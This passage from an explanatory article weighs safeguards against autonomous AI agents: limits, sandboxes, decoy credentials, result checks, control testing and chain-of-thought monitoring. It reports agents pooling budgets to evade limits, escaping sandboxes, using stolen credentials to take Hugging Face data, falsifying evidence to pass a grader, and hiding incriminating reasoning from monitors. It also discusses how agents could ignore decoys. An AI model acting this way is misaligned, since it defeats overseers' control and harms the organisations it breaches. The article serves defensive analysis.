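A separate limit for each agent isn't enough if agents can cooperate. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more budget left. A limit on the whole group would have been harder to get around, but any strict limit also prevents legitimate long tasks.

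#### Permissions

Linux can refuse a system call even when the rest of the program's behavior looks normal. The counterpart for agents is a sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what an agent can reach. Its protection depends on the software that enforces the restrictions. OpenAI's long-running model found a flaw in its sandbox in about an hour and posted its work on a public website. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through previously unknown flaws in a package server they were allowed to use.

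OpenAI has since tried to design its networks so that one compromised task can't reach the internet or other internal networks by itself. But even a perfect sandbox can't prevent harm that an agent does with the access its work requires.

#### Decoys

Some websites add a form field that people can't see, so that only a program will fill it in. This works less well against an AI agent that looks at a screenshot, because the agent can't see the field either. Inside a company, a fake credential may be a better decoy. The agents on the message board quickly tested and shared the real credentials they found on July 10, about a day before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A fake credential among the real ones would probably have given an early warning.

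Those agents had little reason to suspect a trap. An agent that expects decoys could ignore any credential that is easy to find, though this would at least keep it from using real credentials that look similar.

#### Checks on results

An ad network can look at revenue, and a company can check an airline's database to see whether an agent booked a flight. These checks don't depend on how the agent behaved or described its work. But they cover only the result that someone thought to check, so they could miss an agent that books the flight and also copies the customer's data.

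ExploitGym shows how hard it can be to design a good check. OpenAI's scorer would have given full marks for cheating, but the agents expected a stricter one, which gave them a reason to falsify evidence. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that assess how an agent did its work and also reward it for recognizing that a task is broken or for stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task can then score well honestly, which should reduce its reason to cheat.

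#### Testing the defenses together

Defenders can test all of these safeguards with a method from AI control, which assumes that the agent is trying to defeat them. A person or another model plays the opponent, and the defenders measure how much harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Wagner and Soto played much the same role against pH, a monitor that other researchers had built, whereas many studies of bot detection used bots that didn't adapt. Defenders don't need to know a model's goals to use this method, but the test can underestimate the harm if the opponent is less capable than the real agent.

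### Can monitoring keep pace?

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so it expects its safeguards to improve as its models do. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, similarly writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI "to protect against rogue agents in real time" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

METR's tests give this view some support, since stronger monitors caught more, but stronger agents also escaped detection more often. If the best model serves as both agent and monitor, progress may not change the balance between them much. The plan also depends on the monitoring model being trustworthy.

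According to Tech Brew, Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing," partly because models have become better at controlling how they express their thoughts.

Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defense but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to break its restrictions. He was writing about OpenAI's long-running model, which the company had taken offline and then restored with new safeguards. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Mowshowitz objected that the model was still trying to break its restrictions. A more capable successor with the same motives might find ways to break them that the monitor misses.

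This disagreement is partly about when a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI also calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) the primary way to prevent misconduct, and monitoring an added layer. It reports progress on alignment, with Astra receiving about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

That result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that information, some of the drop in flags could reflect missed misconduct rather than less misconduct. Researchers could help distinguish the two by running both models on tasks where they can independently establish what each model did.

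People on both sides of the current dispute about Astra helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), according to TNW (2026). The paper, by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, called chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but promising and recommended further research.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish one measurement for each of their five conditions, so that outsiders can see whether monitoring is getting worse. The three leading developers they reviewed had each published some of these measurements, but none had published all five. They doubt that publishing the measurements will be enough, since OpenAI released Astra despite reporting that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

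Cotra thinks there may be little time to improve matters. At the end of August 2026, she predicted that within six months agents would probably be able to set up and sustain a hidden group of agents inside an AI company. She was unsure people would get another warning as clear as the attack on Hugging Face, because later agents might hide their actions better.
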